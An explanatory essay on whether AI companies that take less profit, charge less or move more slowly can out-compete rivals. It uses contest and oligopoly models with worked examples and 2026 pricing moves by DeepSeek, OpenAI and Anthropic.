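# Can a company that takes less beat one that takes more? Profit restraint and racing in AI competition

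## What "taking less" means, and why it is expected to lose

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) compete for customers, researchers, capital and computing power, and people usually expect this competition to push all of them toward behaving like the most aggressive one. A company can take less by charging less than it could, capping its investors' returns, turning down business or slowing its work. Rivals that give up none of this should then outspend and outgrow it. The opposite claim is that a company that takes less can win, sometimes because it takes less. Working out whether and when that is true requires both game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose) and evidence from AI and older technology markets.

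In the summer of 2026, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released V4 Flash, a coding model that performed close to Claude Opus 4.8, a leading model from the American company Anthropic. DeepSeek charged about 28 cents for an amount of output that cost $25 on the Claude model, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026). A day earlier, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had cut the price of its cheapest model by 80%, while Anthropic kept its best models at premium prices. DeepSeek's lower price does not by itself show that it is choosing to take less than Anthropic, and a company can also hold back on things other than price.

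### Four things a company can take less of

Price restraint means charging less than the price that would maximise the seller's own profit. Suppose it costs a company 20 cents to supply a million tokens (the word fragments AI companies use to meter text). At 60 cents per million, it sells 100 million tokens and makes a profit of $40; at 40 cents it sells 250 million and makes $50; at 30 cents it sells 350 million and makes $35. Cutting the price from 60 cents to 40 raises profit, so only the cut from 40 to 30 can be restraint. Even that depends on the company's plan, because a company that charges 30 cents until its rivals quit, and 60 afterwards, is investing in later profit. Outsiders seldom know a seller's costs and demand well enough to tell these cases apart, and DeepSeek's price of 28 cents could be any of them.

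A profit limit is a rule, usually a legal one, that restricts what owners or investors may take out of a company. For example, a charter might cap investors' returns at a fixed multiple of what they invested. The limit doesn't restrict prices, so the company can still charge as much as customers will pay and spend the surplus on research.

Scope restraint means staying out of businesses, contracts or uses that a company could profitably enter. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the example of refusing to build a facial recognition system because it may undermine civil liberties, and they count the lost revenue among the costs of responsible development. In a more recent case, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once called ads in a chatbot "unsettling" and a last resort. OpenAI began showing them in February 2026, and by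 August its ad business was on track to bring in $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). That figure gives some idea of how much revenue OpenAI had given up by not showing ads earlier.

Speed restraint means developing or releasing a technology more slowly than the company could, usually for safety. In practice, this means extra testing, postponing a release, or abandoning a research project because the results look too risky. It takes money and staff time, and if being first is worth a lot, the company may also lose its lead. Askell and colleagues caution that being first may not be worth so much, because late entrants can learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes. Some of the studies they cite find that these advantages often outweigh the pioneer's own.

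A company can practise any of these without the others. In Stripe's *A conversation with Sam Altman*, recorded at a conference in April 2026, Altman said he would be happy with permanently low margins (the margin is the share of a sale left after the cost of supplying it) so long as OpenAI was huge and growing fast. He also described the most expensive infrastructure project in history. Anthropic has nearly the reverse mix, charging premium prices and mocking OpenAI's advertising in Super Bowl commercials. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock-market prospectus to mean that it will not slow development at the frontier unless the whole industry does. Both companies are frontier labs, meaning that they train some of the most capable AI models in existence, and neither's prices indicate how fast it is developing them. Thin margins may even go with faster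 racing, since a company that relies on high volume needs ever more computing power to serve it. The success of a low-priced AI company is therefore not evidence that caution helps a company compete.

### Two races to the bottom

The phrase "race to the bottom" is confusing in the same way. It means competition that pushes every competitor to lower a standard, which may be price or safety.

In a race to the bottom on price, sellers undercut one another until little margin remains. Sellers would all prefer that prices stayed high, so for them this is a failure to cooperate, but Askell and colleagues point out that the effect on customers is mostly good. American businesses have already seen some of this benefit. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that the price they effectively paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026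 to 68 cents by September, according to payment data from Ramp, a corporate spending management company. The drop was partly due to customers switching to simpler models. However, a company can also price below cost to drive competitors out, and its customers may face higher prices later.

A race to the bottom on safety can leave everyone worse off, including people who never bought the product. Askell and colleagues describe how this happens. One company cuts its testing to release sooner, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut their testing too. They all end up in roughly the same positions as if nobody had cut testing, but every system is riskier. The pressure seems strongest on whoever is behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option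 more often than those who were ahead, and once both sides had chosen it, they tended to keep choosing it.

Fierce competition does not always have this effect. Drug makers race to reach the market but rarely cut safety to get there first. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) attributes this to regulators, lawsuits and damaged reputations, which make a failure expensive for the company responsible. In theory, something similar can happen in AI. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one supplier of a language model and several competing businesses that build on it and bear the cost of accidents. Competition generally leads those businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The supplier may spend too little, because it does not collect the full value of its safety work. But the model covers everyday errors, such as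 a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and leaves out catastrophes, which are the main reason people worry about an AI race.

### The default argument, with numbers

The belief that restraint loses is usually informal, but a standard model can make it exact using four terms. A contest is a competition in which each side can raise its chance of winning a prize by putting in more effort. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) lists lawsuits, election campaigns and rivalries between siblings as examples. A competitor's stake is the difference between what it gets if it wins and what it gets if it loses, so a company that would earn $10 billion in first place and $4 billion in second has a stake of $6 billion. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing only its own. For example, two shops are in equilibrium if both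 open on Sundays and either would lose customers by closing alone. A commitment is a promise or arrangement that rivals can see and that is hard to undo, so a profit cap in a company's charter is a commitment but Altman's remark about advertising was not.

The simplest contest model works like a raffle in which each unit of effort earns one ticket and the winner is drawn at random. The economist Gordon Tullock developed this model to study lobbying. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a survey of contest models, describes it as particularly well suited to market competition, where rewards are partial and extra spending brings smaller and smaller gains.

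Call the two players' stakes v₁ and v₂ and their efforts x₁ and x₂. Player 1 wins with probability x₁/(x₁+x₂), so its expected payoff is

v₁x₁/(x₁+x₂) − x₁

It adds effort until one more unit costs exactly what it brings in, which happens when v₁x₂/(x₁+x₂)² = 1. For player 2 the condition is v₂x₁/(x₁+x₂)² = 1. Dividing one by the other gives x₁/x₂ = v₁/v₂, which means that the players spend in proportion to their stakes. Putting that back into the first condition gives player 1's effort and its chance of winning:

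x₁ = v₁²v₂/(v₁+v₂)²

chance of winning = v₁/(v₁+v₂)

This agrees with the general solution that *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) derives for any number of players.

Suppose two companies start with equal stakes of 100, and the second adopts a restraint that halves or quarters what winning is worth to it.

| Stakes | Efforts | Chances of winning | Payoffs after effort |
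|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 25 and 25 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 25 and 25 |
| 100 and 50 | 22.2 and 11.1 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 44.4 and 5.6 |
| 100 and 25 | 16 and 4 | 4/5 and 1/5 | 64 and 1 |

When the stakes are 100 for the unrestrained company and 50 for the restrained one, the unrestrained company spends less than it did before and wins more often. The restrained company would be worse off if it matched its rival's spending of 22.2. It would have an even chance at 50, worth 25, and would keep 2.8 after subtracting what it spent, half of what it keeps by spending 11.1.

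The pattern is general. *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations* (Nti, 1999) showed that a player's expected profit rises with its own stake and falls with its competitor's. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) reviews literature that finds the same for the chance of winning. Nti also found that when the player with the smaller stake lowers it further, both players reduce their effort. But when the leader, the player with the larger stake, lowers its stake, the rival puts in more effort. For example, cutting the leader's stake from 100 to 80, against a rival's 50, raises the rival's effort from 11.1 to 11.8.

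Other contest rules can give the low-stake player even worse odds. Hirshleifer studied contests in which success depends on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio. In his example, with stakes of 400 and 100, the low-stake player makes no effort and has a 6.7% chance of winning, compared with 20% in the raffle. Its expected payoff is still slightly higher than in the raffle (6.7 instead of 4), because it spends nothing.

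In the model, price restraint, profit limits and scope restraint all reduce the stake, which is whatever winning is worth to the people who decide. Those people may have reasons besides profit, so the size of the reduction is less clear than the arithmetic suggests. A company whose leaders want above all to shape the technology could cap its investors' returns and still compete as hard as if its stake were 100. Speed restraint limits effort and leaves the stake unchanged. If both stakes are 100 and one company holds its effort to 11.1, its rival's best reply is 22.2, and the slower company's chance of winning drops to one third, as before. But its payoff is 22.2, not far below the 25 it would have had from racing flat out.

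The mathematics is sound, so anyone who thinks restraint can win has to dispute what goes into it. At least one of these assumptions must fail:

- Rivals do not react to the restraint. In the raffle a rival adjusts its effort to the new stakes and does nothing else. A real one that sees a commitment to low margins might decide that the market is no longer worth entering.
- Customers, staff and partners do not care about it. If they do, the company's effort gets cheaper, and in the equations of Díaz-García and colleagues only the ratio of cost to stake affects the odds. A company with a stake of 50 that can hire, borrow and sell at half its rival's cost is back to an even chance.
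- Money is not scarce. The model lets each company buy all the effort worth buying. Where funds can run out, the company that spends less may outlast the one that spends more, although thin margins also leave less in the bank.
- The race does not endanger the racers. The winner of the raffle collects its prize however hard both sides pushed, an assumption that Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) both drop.

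Even if all four assumptions hold, the company with half the stake wins one time in three, so a single restrained company that comes out ahead is weak evidence against the default argument. Better evidence would show that one of the assumptions fails by enough to offset the restrained company's lower chance of winning.

### What counts as winning

A market has several prizes, whereas the raffle has only one. Whether OpenAI or Anthropic was ahead in 2026 depended on which prize an observer counted.

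Market share already depends on which measure is used. In July, almost 44% of the American businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic and almost 40% paid OpenAI (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*), though the sample leans toward technology companies. OpenAI was growing faster, and Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, interpreted the Ramp data as a shift in its favour. In an August survey, 162 enterprises named the platform they mainly used to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Of these, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Measured by tokens, OpenAI was gaining share by charging an effective 48 cents per million against Anthropic's 90, and Ramp's economist, quoted by Roytburg, said Anthropic probably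 still had some pricing power.

The companies rank differently on profit, and the accounting matters. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Landymore puts its operating loss for the same quarter at more than $10.9 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion on that revenue. Mowshowitz attributes the loss to a rise in the value of Anthropic's shares, which forced the company to revalue notes it had issued, and puts its cash flow for the first half of the year at positive $3.9 billion.

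A third meaning of winning is survival. A company can trail in share and profit for years and still win in this sense if it has money left when its rivals have none. Mowshowitz counts about $131 billion on hand at Anthropic, which is a better guide to how long it can keep going than a quarter's sales.

Finally, a company may stay small and still force larger competitors to match its prices, contracts or safety practices. Only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp's platform used open-source or Chinese models in September 2026. Yet Roytburg reports that OpenAI's finance chief was telling investors that month that one of OpenAI's models now cost less than some Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Cheap Chinese models may already have pushed prices down despite their low adoption, although OpenAI and Anthropic were also undercutting each other.

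## How a commitment to low margins changes what rivals do

A rival in the raffle model chooses only its effort, but in a market it also decides how much to produce and what to charge. A company that has visibly committed to thin margins can influence both decisions. Economists worked out how in the 1980s while studying why owners who want profit might pay their managers to pursue something else.

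### Managers who sell too much

An owner may gain by handing decisions to a manager with different goals, because competitors will behave differently toward that manager. John Vickers gave an early account of this idea, called strategic delegation, in 1985. Fershtman and Judd developed it in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), as did Sklivas in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (1987).

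In Fershtman and Judd's model, each company's owner first writes a contract that ties the manager's pay to a mix of profit and sales revenue. The managers, who know each other's contracts, then decide how much to produce. The more a contract rewards revenue, the less the manager worries about costs and the more the manager produces.

Suppose two companies sell the same product, each unit costs 3 to make, and the market price is 15 minus the total number of units sold. If both managers maximise profit, each company makes 4 units, the price is 7 and each company earns 16. Now suppose one owner tells the manager to maximise revenue and ignore costs. That company makes 6 units. The other manager still maximises profit and cuts production to 3 units, because making a fourth would now reduce profit. The price falls to 6. The first company earns 3 on each of its 6 units, or 18 in total, and its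 rival earns 9.

The first company gains only because its rival cuts output. If the rival had kept making 4 units, the price would have dropped to 5 and the first company would have earned only 12.

The contract matters because an announcement alone would not work. If a profit-maximising company announced that it would make 6 units and its rival cut output to 3, the company would then want to make only 4.5 units, which would earn it the highest possible profit, 20.25. The rival, knowing this, would not cut its output to 3. A manager whose pay depends on revenue would not want to make fewer than the 6 units announced.

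But the other owner can do the same. When both choose their contracts strategically, each puts four-fifths of the weight on revenue. Each company then makes 4.8 units and earns 11.5, less than it would if neither owner had put any weight on revenue.

### A company that cares about its customers

Many companies claim to care about their customers, and this can have the same effect as ignoring costs, which few would say they do. Economists measure what customers gain by consumer surplus, the difference between what customers are willing to pay and what they do pay. Suppose firm 1 maximises its profit plus a fraction θ of consumer surplus, while firm 2 maximises profit alone. If θ is 0, firm 1 also maximises only profit, and if θ is 1, it values a dollar of consumer surplus as much as a dollar of its own profit.

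Let the price minus the cost per unit be A − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the quantities the two firms make. Consumer surplus is then half the square of the total quantity, so firm 1 maximises

(A − q₁ − q₂)q₁ + (θ/2)(q₁ + q₂)²

It expands until one more unit adds nothing to this sum, which happens when

A − 2q₁ − q₂ + θ(q₁ + q₂) = 0

Firm 2's condition is the same without the last term, so it makes q₂ = (A − q₁)/2. Each extra unit from firm 1 leads it to make half a unit less. Solving the two conditions together gives

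q₁ = A(1 + θ)/(3 − θ)

q₂ = A(1 − θ)/(3 − θ)

The price minus cost comes to A(1 − θ)/(3 − θ) as well, so firm 1's profit is

A²(1 − θ²)/(3 − θ)²

This rises with θ at first, because the slope has the same sign as 1 − 3θ, and it peaks at θ = 1/3. With A = 12, the same market as in the example of the two managers, the results are:

| θ of firm 1 | Units made by firms 1 and 2 | Price minus cost | Profits of firms 1 and 2 | Consumer surplus |
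|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 | 32 |
| 1/3 | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 | 40.5 |
| 3/5 | 8 and 2 | 2 | 16 and 4 | 50 |
| 1 | 12 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 72 |

At θ = 1/3, the customer-minded firm has two thirds of the market and twice its rival's profit, and its customers are better off too. At θ = 3/5, it earns the same as it would have as an ordinary company, though its rival has only a fifth of the market. Above 3/5, it earns less than it would have as an ordinary company. Kopel and Brand (2012), in *Socially responsible firms and endogenous choice of strategic incentives*, found that profit rises and then falls in the same way in a model where both firms can also hire managers. The customer-minded firm had the larger share and the higher profit as long as the two firms' costs were similar.

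Firm 1's low margin is price restraint if we take its rival's output as given, because Firm 1 could earn more by making 4.5 units and charging more for each. Over both stages, though, the low margin is its most profitable plan. Firm 1 also gets ahead by making 50% more than it otherwise would. For an AI company, this would mean buying more computing power, so the argument doesn't support speed restraint.

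Planer-Friedrich (2020) points out in *Strategic (Corporate) Social Responsibility* that the argument works even if customers won't pay more for a responsible company's product. It would also work if the company's concern for customers were purely tactical, as long as rivals believed it.

### What happens when others copy it

Firm 1 earns 18 only if firm 2 remains an ordinary company. If firm 2 adopts its best reply, a θ of 1/6, its profit rises from 9 to 9.6 and firm 1's falls from 18 to 13.4. *Why Firms Should Care for all Consumers* (Planer-Friedrich and Sahm, 2015) shows that when both firms choose θ at the same time, each settles on (5 − √17)/4, or about 0.22. With A = 12, each firm then makes about 4.7 units and earns 12.3 instead of 16. Consumer surplus rises from 32 to about 44, which is more than the two firms lose together.

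A firm that fixes its θ before its rival can respond will choose about 0.48 and earn 14, against 6.4 for the rival. It would earn 16 if neither firm could commit. A company that judges itself by market share might still be happy to go first, though its investors might object to the lower profit.

Planer-Friedrich gives an example of rivals copying a commitment to low margins. The drug maker GlaxoSmithKline decided to sell larger volumes at lower prices in the least developed countries, hoping for a competitive advantage, and other companies followed. But if a commitment carries a fixed cost of its own, such as certification and reporting, there are equilibria in which one firm commits and the other does not follow because the expense is not worthwhile.

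The effect also depends on whose customers the company cares about. In *Why firms should care for customers* (2001), Königstein and Müller considered firms that each value only their own buyers' welfare. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm show that when two such firms sell identical products, each responds to the other by putting more weight on its customers' welfare. The best reply to an ordinary rival is a weight of 1/2, the best reply to 1/2 is 2/3, the best reply to 2/3 is 3/4, and so on up to 1, where both firms sell at cost and make no profit. Concern for their own customers thus drives the firms into a race to the bottom on price. A firm that values all consumers competes less aggressively, because its rival's sales also benefit people whose welfare it values.

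Companies can copy each other without losing money if their products are worth more together, like a chip and the software that runs on it. When either firm produces more, it raises demand for the other's product. Planer-Friedrich finds that both earn more if both care about consumers. Something similar can happen when a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Fanti and Buccella, in *Profitability of Corporate Social Responsibility in Network Industries*, find that a positive weight on consumers can be the most profitable choice if this effect is strong enough.

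### Keeping newcomers out

A commitment to thin margins can also keep a rival from entering. Suppose firm 1 has the market to itself, still with A = 12, and a newcomer would have to spend 6 to enter. Without the threat of entry, firm 1 would make 6 units, charge 6 above cost and earn 36. If the newcomer entered and both firms adjusted as well as they could, firm 1 would earn only 14. Under Planer-Friedrich's formulas, firm 1 can prevent entry by committing to θ = 1/2. The newcomer would then earn exactly 6 before its entry cost, leaving no profit, so it stays out. Firm 1 makes 8 units, charges 4 above cost and earns 32.

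Customers in this example pay the same price as they would with two ordinary competitors. If entry were cheaper, the monopolist would need a larger θ to keep a rival out, and customers would pay less. If the entry cost were between 6 and 16, they would pay more, because a modest commitment would be enough to keep out a rival whose entry would have lowered the price further.

Thin margins can have a similar effect on companies already in the market. Planer-Friedrich considers a case where fixed costs are about 5.5 per company at this scale. Four ordinary companies could each make a small profit. If the companies all choose θ strategically, only two can cover their fixed costs, and each earns about 6.8 after paying them. Together, those two produce slightly less than the four would have. Customers gain from restraint only if it doesn't drive out too many sellers.

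### Why the result reverses when companies set prices

So far, the companies have chosen quantities and let the market determine the price. Many real companies instead set a price and sell to anyone who will pay it, which changes the rival's best reply.

Take two companies with similar but not identical products, and let each one's sales be 5, minus its own margin per unit, plus three quarters of the other's margin. If both maximise profit, each charges 4 above cost, sells 4 units and earns 16, as before. Now suppose company 1 commits to charging only 3 above cost. If its rival stayed at 4, company 1 would sell 5 units and earn 15. But the rival cuts its own margin to 3.625 to win back some of the customers it lost, so company 1 earns 14.2 and the rival earns 13.1. Customers pay less, but both companies earn less than they did before the commitment.

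A commitment to a higher margin, by contrast, raises the company's profit. If company 1 commits to charging 5 above cost, its rival profits by raising its own margin to 4.375. Company 1 then earns 16.4, more than it started with, and its rival earns even more, 19.1.

Economists call two companies' choices strategic substitutes if an increase by one makes the other want to choose less, and strategic complements if it makes the other want to choose more. Quantities were strategic substitutes in the earlier examples, since an extra unit from firm 1 led firm 2 to make half a unit less. Prices are strategic complements in this example, because when one firm raises or cuts its price, the other does the same. The terms describe how companies respond to each other, not whether their products are used together or in place of each other.

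Planer-Friedrich shows that when firms compete on price, each does best with a θ of zero. In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners go further and penalise their managers for sales, so that they price less aggressively. Sklivas writes that when owners set incentives strategically, companies that choose quantities move toward perfect competition, while companies that choose prices move toward collusion. Fershtman and Judd note that companies with distinct products would still behave as in the first examples if they competed on quantity, so the difference comes from competing on price, not from having distinct products.

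### Scarce and plentiful computing power

Whether AI companies compete on quantity or price probably depends on how much spare computing power they have. Suppose two of them sell the same service, the margin (price minus running cost) is again 12 minus total sales, and each has enough chips to supply 4 units. The market clears at a margin of 4, and each earns 16. If one cuts its margin to 3, it attracts new customers but has no chips to serve them, so it still sells 4 units and earns 12. If it raises its margin to 5, it sells 3 units and earns 15, so neither company gains by changing its margin.

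If each company instead has enough chips for the whole market, the one that prices slightly below 4 sells all 8 units and earns nearly 32. The other has to respond, and if the services are identical, the undercutting ends only when both are selling at cost.

When computing power is scarce, the important decision comes before pricing, when companies choose how much of it to build or rent. A company that has publicly signed for enough chips to supply 6 units may persuade its rival to order enough for only 3. If the company cares about its customers, it also has a reason to use all those chips instead of leaving some idle and charging more. When computing power is plentiful, a promise of permanently low prices mostly invites rivals to lower theirs.

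The two situations can exist at once. A company may have to ration its newest model, which needs a lot of computing power, while competing on price for an older one that dozens of others can match. Anyone with suitable hardware can run open-weight models as a business, which pushes that part of the market toward price competition. OpenAI's 80% price cut looks like price competition, although falling costs could also explain it.

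Altman's remark about permanently low margins is not binding. The data centre project he described in the same conversation is much harder to undo, so if anything makes rivals retreat, it will be that project.

### Will a rival really retreat?

A commitment to low margins can make a rival pull back only if the rival knows about it. Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know each other's contracts, arguing that companies rarely change contracts, so competitors eventually work out the terms. They add that each owner would want the other side to know. Planer-Friedrich suggests that a company could commit by signing a charter or by hiring an executive whose preferences are well known. Either would have to be hard to reverse, because once its rival has pulled back, a company can always make more money by returning to ordinary profit maximisation.

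Fershtman and Judd prove that owners' incentives to distort their managers' goals disappear as the number of companies grows, and Planer-Friedrich finds the same for θ. The AI frontier has few enough companies for the effect to survive. Uncertainty about costs also weakens the effect, but less so when all companies' costs move together, for example because they depend on the price of the same input. Companies that buy similar chips from the same supplier are close to that case.

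The hardest condition to meet may be that the rival is free and willing to retreat. If the customer-minded firm has θ = 1/3 and its rival keeps making 4 units, the rival earns 8 instead of 9, while the customer-minded firm earns 12 instead of the 18 it expected. If the customer-minded firm then accepts that the rival will not retreat, it cuts its own output to 5.6. The rival now earns 9.6, more than it would have earned by retreating, and the customer-minded firm earns 13.4, less than if it had never adopted the commitment.

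Fershtman and Judd recognise this problem. If an owner can order a manager to produce a fixed amount, no contract between a rival owner and its manager can make that company produce less. They argue that owners would not want such rigid orders when demand or costs are uncertain, because the manager could not respond to changes. But an AI company that has already signed long contracts for computing power has, in effect, committed itself to a fixed output, and so has one whose leaders care more about being at the frontier than about the profit on the last unit sold.

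Laboratory experiments give another reason for doubt. In an ultimatum game, one participant proposes how to divide a sum of points and another accepts or rejects the division, and rejection leaves both with nothing. Someone who cared only about points would accept any positive offer, yet participants often reject offers they find too low. Planer-Friedrich ran the usual version alongside two in which the proposer could also give points to a third party, either a charity or another person in the laboratory. Responders were somewhat more likely to accept when the third party received more, but their own share mattered more to them. Rejections were most common in the version with another person, where proposers gave generously to the third party at the responder's expense. The game involves bargaining without managers or markets, so it tests only the assumption that people will settle for a smaller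 share when that is the best they can get. A board answering to shareholders may well be more willing to settle.

The evidence from actual companies is mixed. *Executive compensation in oligopolies* (2000) estimated how managers' pay depended on profits and sales. It did not confirm the pattern that the theory predicts, and the relationship varied a great deal across firms and industries. Planer-Friedrich reviews studies of whether socially responsible companies earn more. Some find that they do and others that they don't, and meta-analyses suggest little effect either way. The studies show some tendency toward losses in the short run and gains in the long run, which would fit a story in which low margins first hurt every company and then reduce the number of competitors. But social responsibility in these studies covers everything from pollution to philanthropy, so they are a poor test of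 a commitment to low margins.

### How low should a socially minded AI company price?

The models so far describe how rivals respond to a company that cares about its customers. In *Price of Intelligence*, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) ask what an AI company that really cares about society should charge. The paper discloses that Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

They start from a standard result called Lerner's rule. A company that maximises profit sets its price so that its margin, as a share of the price, equals 1/ε, where ε is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage of sales it loses when it raises its price by 1%. Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 with a number M that reflects everything the company cares about:

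(price − cost)/price = M/ε

If a million tokens cost 20 cents to supply and ε is 3, a company with M = 1 charges 30 cents. One with M = 1/2 charges 24 cents, and one with M = 1.2 charges just over 33 cents.

Concern for overall welfare lowers M, because a high price turns away customers who would have gained more from the service than it cost to supply. Two other concerns can raise M. If the AI competes with poorly paid workers, a low price may hurt people the company particularly wants to protect. And if the company wants to avoid disrupting the labour market, it may keep M higher at first to give workers time to change jobs.

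Lehr and Restrepo estimated the size of these effects for 525 American occupations, assuming an AI could do the work of each at half the cost of a human. A company that only maximised profit would at first charge 32% above its costs, rising to 50% in the long run as workers left the occupation and stopped competing with it. A company willing to give up $1 of profit to create $2 of value for the economy would charge about 15% above its costs at first and 20% eventually. Concern for poorer households changed these figures very little, partly because people in low-paid jobs often live in households that are not poor. Cashiers, for example, are on average at the 42nd percentile of household income.

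Concern about disruption made more of a difference. A company that cared about profit and stable jobs, but not about welfare in general, would charge more than a profit maximiser in the short run, especially for AI that replaced low-paid workers. One that cared about all three would start with a markup of 33% on AI competing with the lowest-paid workers and 15% on AI competing with the highest-paid, then move to 20% everywhere as workers adjusted. If AI creates new products without replacing anybody, the company has no jobs to protect and should price close to cost. Lehr and Restrepo leave out catastrophic risks, so their case for cheap and widespread access applies only to systems that are safe to spread widely.

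Their main model also assumes that the company is a monopolist. Restraint was profitable in the duopoly because it led the rival to produce less, and a monopolist has no rival. A monopolist facing A = 12 earns 36 if it maximises profit and 34.6 if it adopts the θ of 1/3 that raised firm 1's profit from 16 to 18 in the duopoly. A socially minded company can therefore use the modified rule to decide how much profit to give up, but not to predict whether it will beat a competitor that gives up none.

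An extension adds several companies that compete on quantity, but they are identical and all equally socially minded. Competition reduces the effect of their social-mindedness on prices. With the same cost and elasticity as before, and once human workers have left the occupation, a socially minded monopolist charges 24 cents, while a profit-maximising one would charge 30. With three companies, the prices are 21.2 and 22.5 cents.

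## Cheap and open models in the AI market

When companies compete by setting prices, a commitment to a low price mostly leads rivals to lower theirs. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, thinks companies that charge less will win anyway. "Those who take more will be defeated by those who take less," he told investors in May 2026, according to the translation in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (2026). DeepSeek has sold cheap models since 2024, which makes it the AI market's closest test of price restraint.

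The remark comes from a leaked recording, and DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is authentic. Beliūnas (2026) points out in *DeepSeek's leaked investor call* that the transcript's pricing figures fit ones the company had already published.

### DeepSeek's prices since 2024

DeepSeek set off a price war among Chinese developers in May 2024 with its V2 model. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* traces V2's low price to two design changes that made models much cheaper to run. One reduced the memory needed to process long texts, and the other used only a small part of the model for each token. Zhipu cut one of its prices five days later, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed.

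That July, Liang said the reaction had surprised him. According to Asia Business Daily's *"Stop Fare Evasion Now," Criticized by China*, he said he had set the price slightly above cost, on the principle of neither losing money nor making excessive profits, and denied that he was trying to win users. He believed the big companies had much higher costs and were therefore selling at a loss when they matched his price.

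DeepSeek's prices have since moved in both directions:

| Date | Model | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | V2 | $0.28 |
| Early 2025 | R1 | $2.19 |
| April 2026 | V4 Pro | $3.48 |
| May 2026 | V4 Pro | $0.87 |
| Early August 2026 | V4 Flash | $0.28 |
| From 16 August 2026 | V4 Pro | $3.96 at peak hours, $1.98 otherwise |
| From 16 August 2026 | V4 Flash | $1.32 at peak hours, $0.66 otherwise |
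| September 2026 | V4.1 Flash | $1.20 at peak hours, $0.60 otherwise |

V4 Pro was expensive at first because DeepSeek lacked high-end computing power. Digital Pakistan, citing Reuters, reported that the company expected the price to fall sharply once Huawei's new machines arrived in large numbers in the second half of the year. DeepSeek cut the price by three quarters well before then, first as a promotion and then permanently, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek permanently reduces the price of its flagship V4 model*. Liang told his investors that staff had been unhappy with the high price and cheered in the company chat when it came down.

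In August, DeepSeek raised its peak prices more than fourfold, which took V4 Pro above its launch price. According to *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026), the company said it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably". The peak hours listed in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* are office hours in Beijing, 35 hours a week, so customers now have more reason to move work to quieter times.

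### Liang's argument for charging less

Liang's reasoning resembles an auction in which the lowest bid wins. If a company hopes to collect 5% of the world's economic output from AI, a rival content with 1% can beat it by offering customers a better deal, and that rival will lose in turn to one content with 0.1%. The bidding has a lower limit because a company that takes too little cannot survive. In the Chinese text of the talk, hosted by the financial site Gelonghui, Liang also says DeepSeek's rule is to charge enough to earn back the cost of its hardware in ten months, which he equates with about a sixfold return.

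He says explicitly that this does not maximise profit, because doubling DeepSeek's prices would barely reduce the number of tokens customers buy and so would nearly double revenue. Suppose DeepSeek sold 100 units at $6 each, and each cost $1 to supply. Its profit would be $500. If it could charge $12 and lose only five sales, its profit would be $1,045, so by charging $6 it would be giving up more than half of what it could earn.

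The August increase is hard to reconcile with the ten-month rule. If a price of 28 cents paid for V4 Flash's hardware in ten months, 66 cents would pay for it in a little over four months and $1.32 in about two. Hardware may have become more expensive, or the old price may have been too low to meet the rule. DeepSeek may also have decided to take more profit. It was raising money and preparing to go public at the time.

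The auction has another weakness. *DeepSeeks Plan for AGI is the Costco Hot Dog*, a blog post on the talk, argues that the lowest bidder wins only in a commodity market where customers can switch at almost no cost. Apple has kept some of the highest margins in consumer electronics for two decades because its customers don't see other phones as equivalent.

### What rivals did

OpenAI's price cuts of July 2026 look like a response to cheap models, although OpenAI credits efficiency. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes how OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, helped rewrite the software that runs it. The work cut serving costs by 20% and made token generation over 15% more efficient. Even if those gains are separate, together they lower costs by only about 30%, while the price of Luna, the cheapest model in the family, fell by 80%.

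OpenAI also mentions years of earlier improvements. But Luna had been on sale for only three weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), so most of those improvements must already have existed when OpenAI set the original price. The cuts also point to competition, since OpenAI took 80% off the model closest to the cheap Chinese ones, 20% off the middle one and nothing off Sol.

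Sol's price later fell from $30 per million output tokens in July, according to the trade site Noqta, to $20 by September, according to the price list in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026). The Next Web reports that Google repeatedly cut the prices of its Gemini models to compete with open-weight models.

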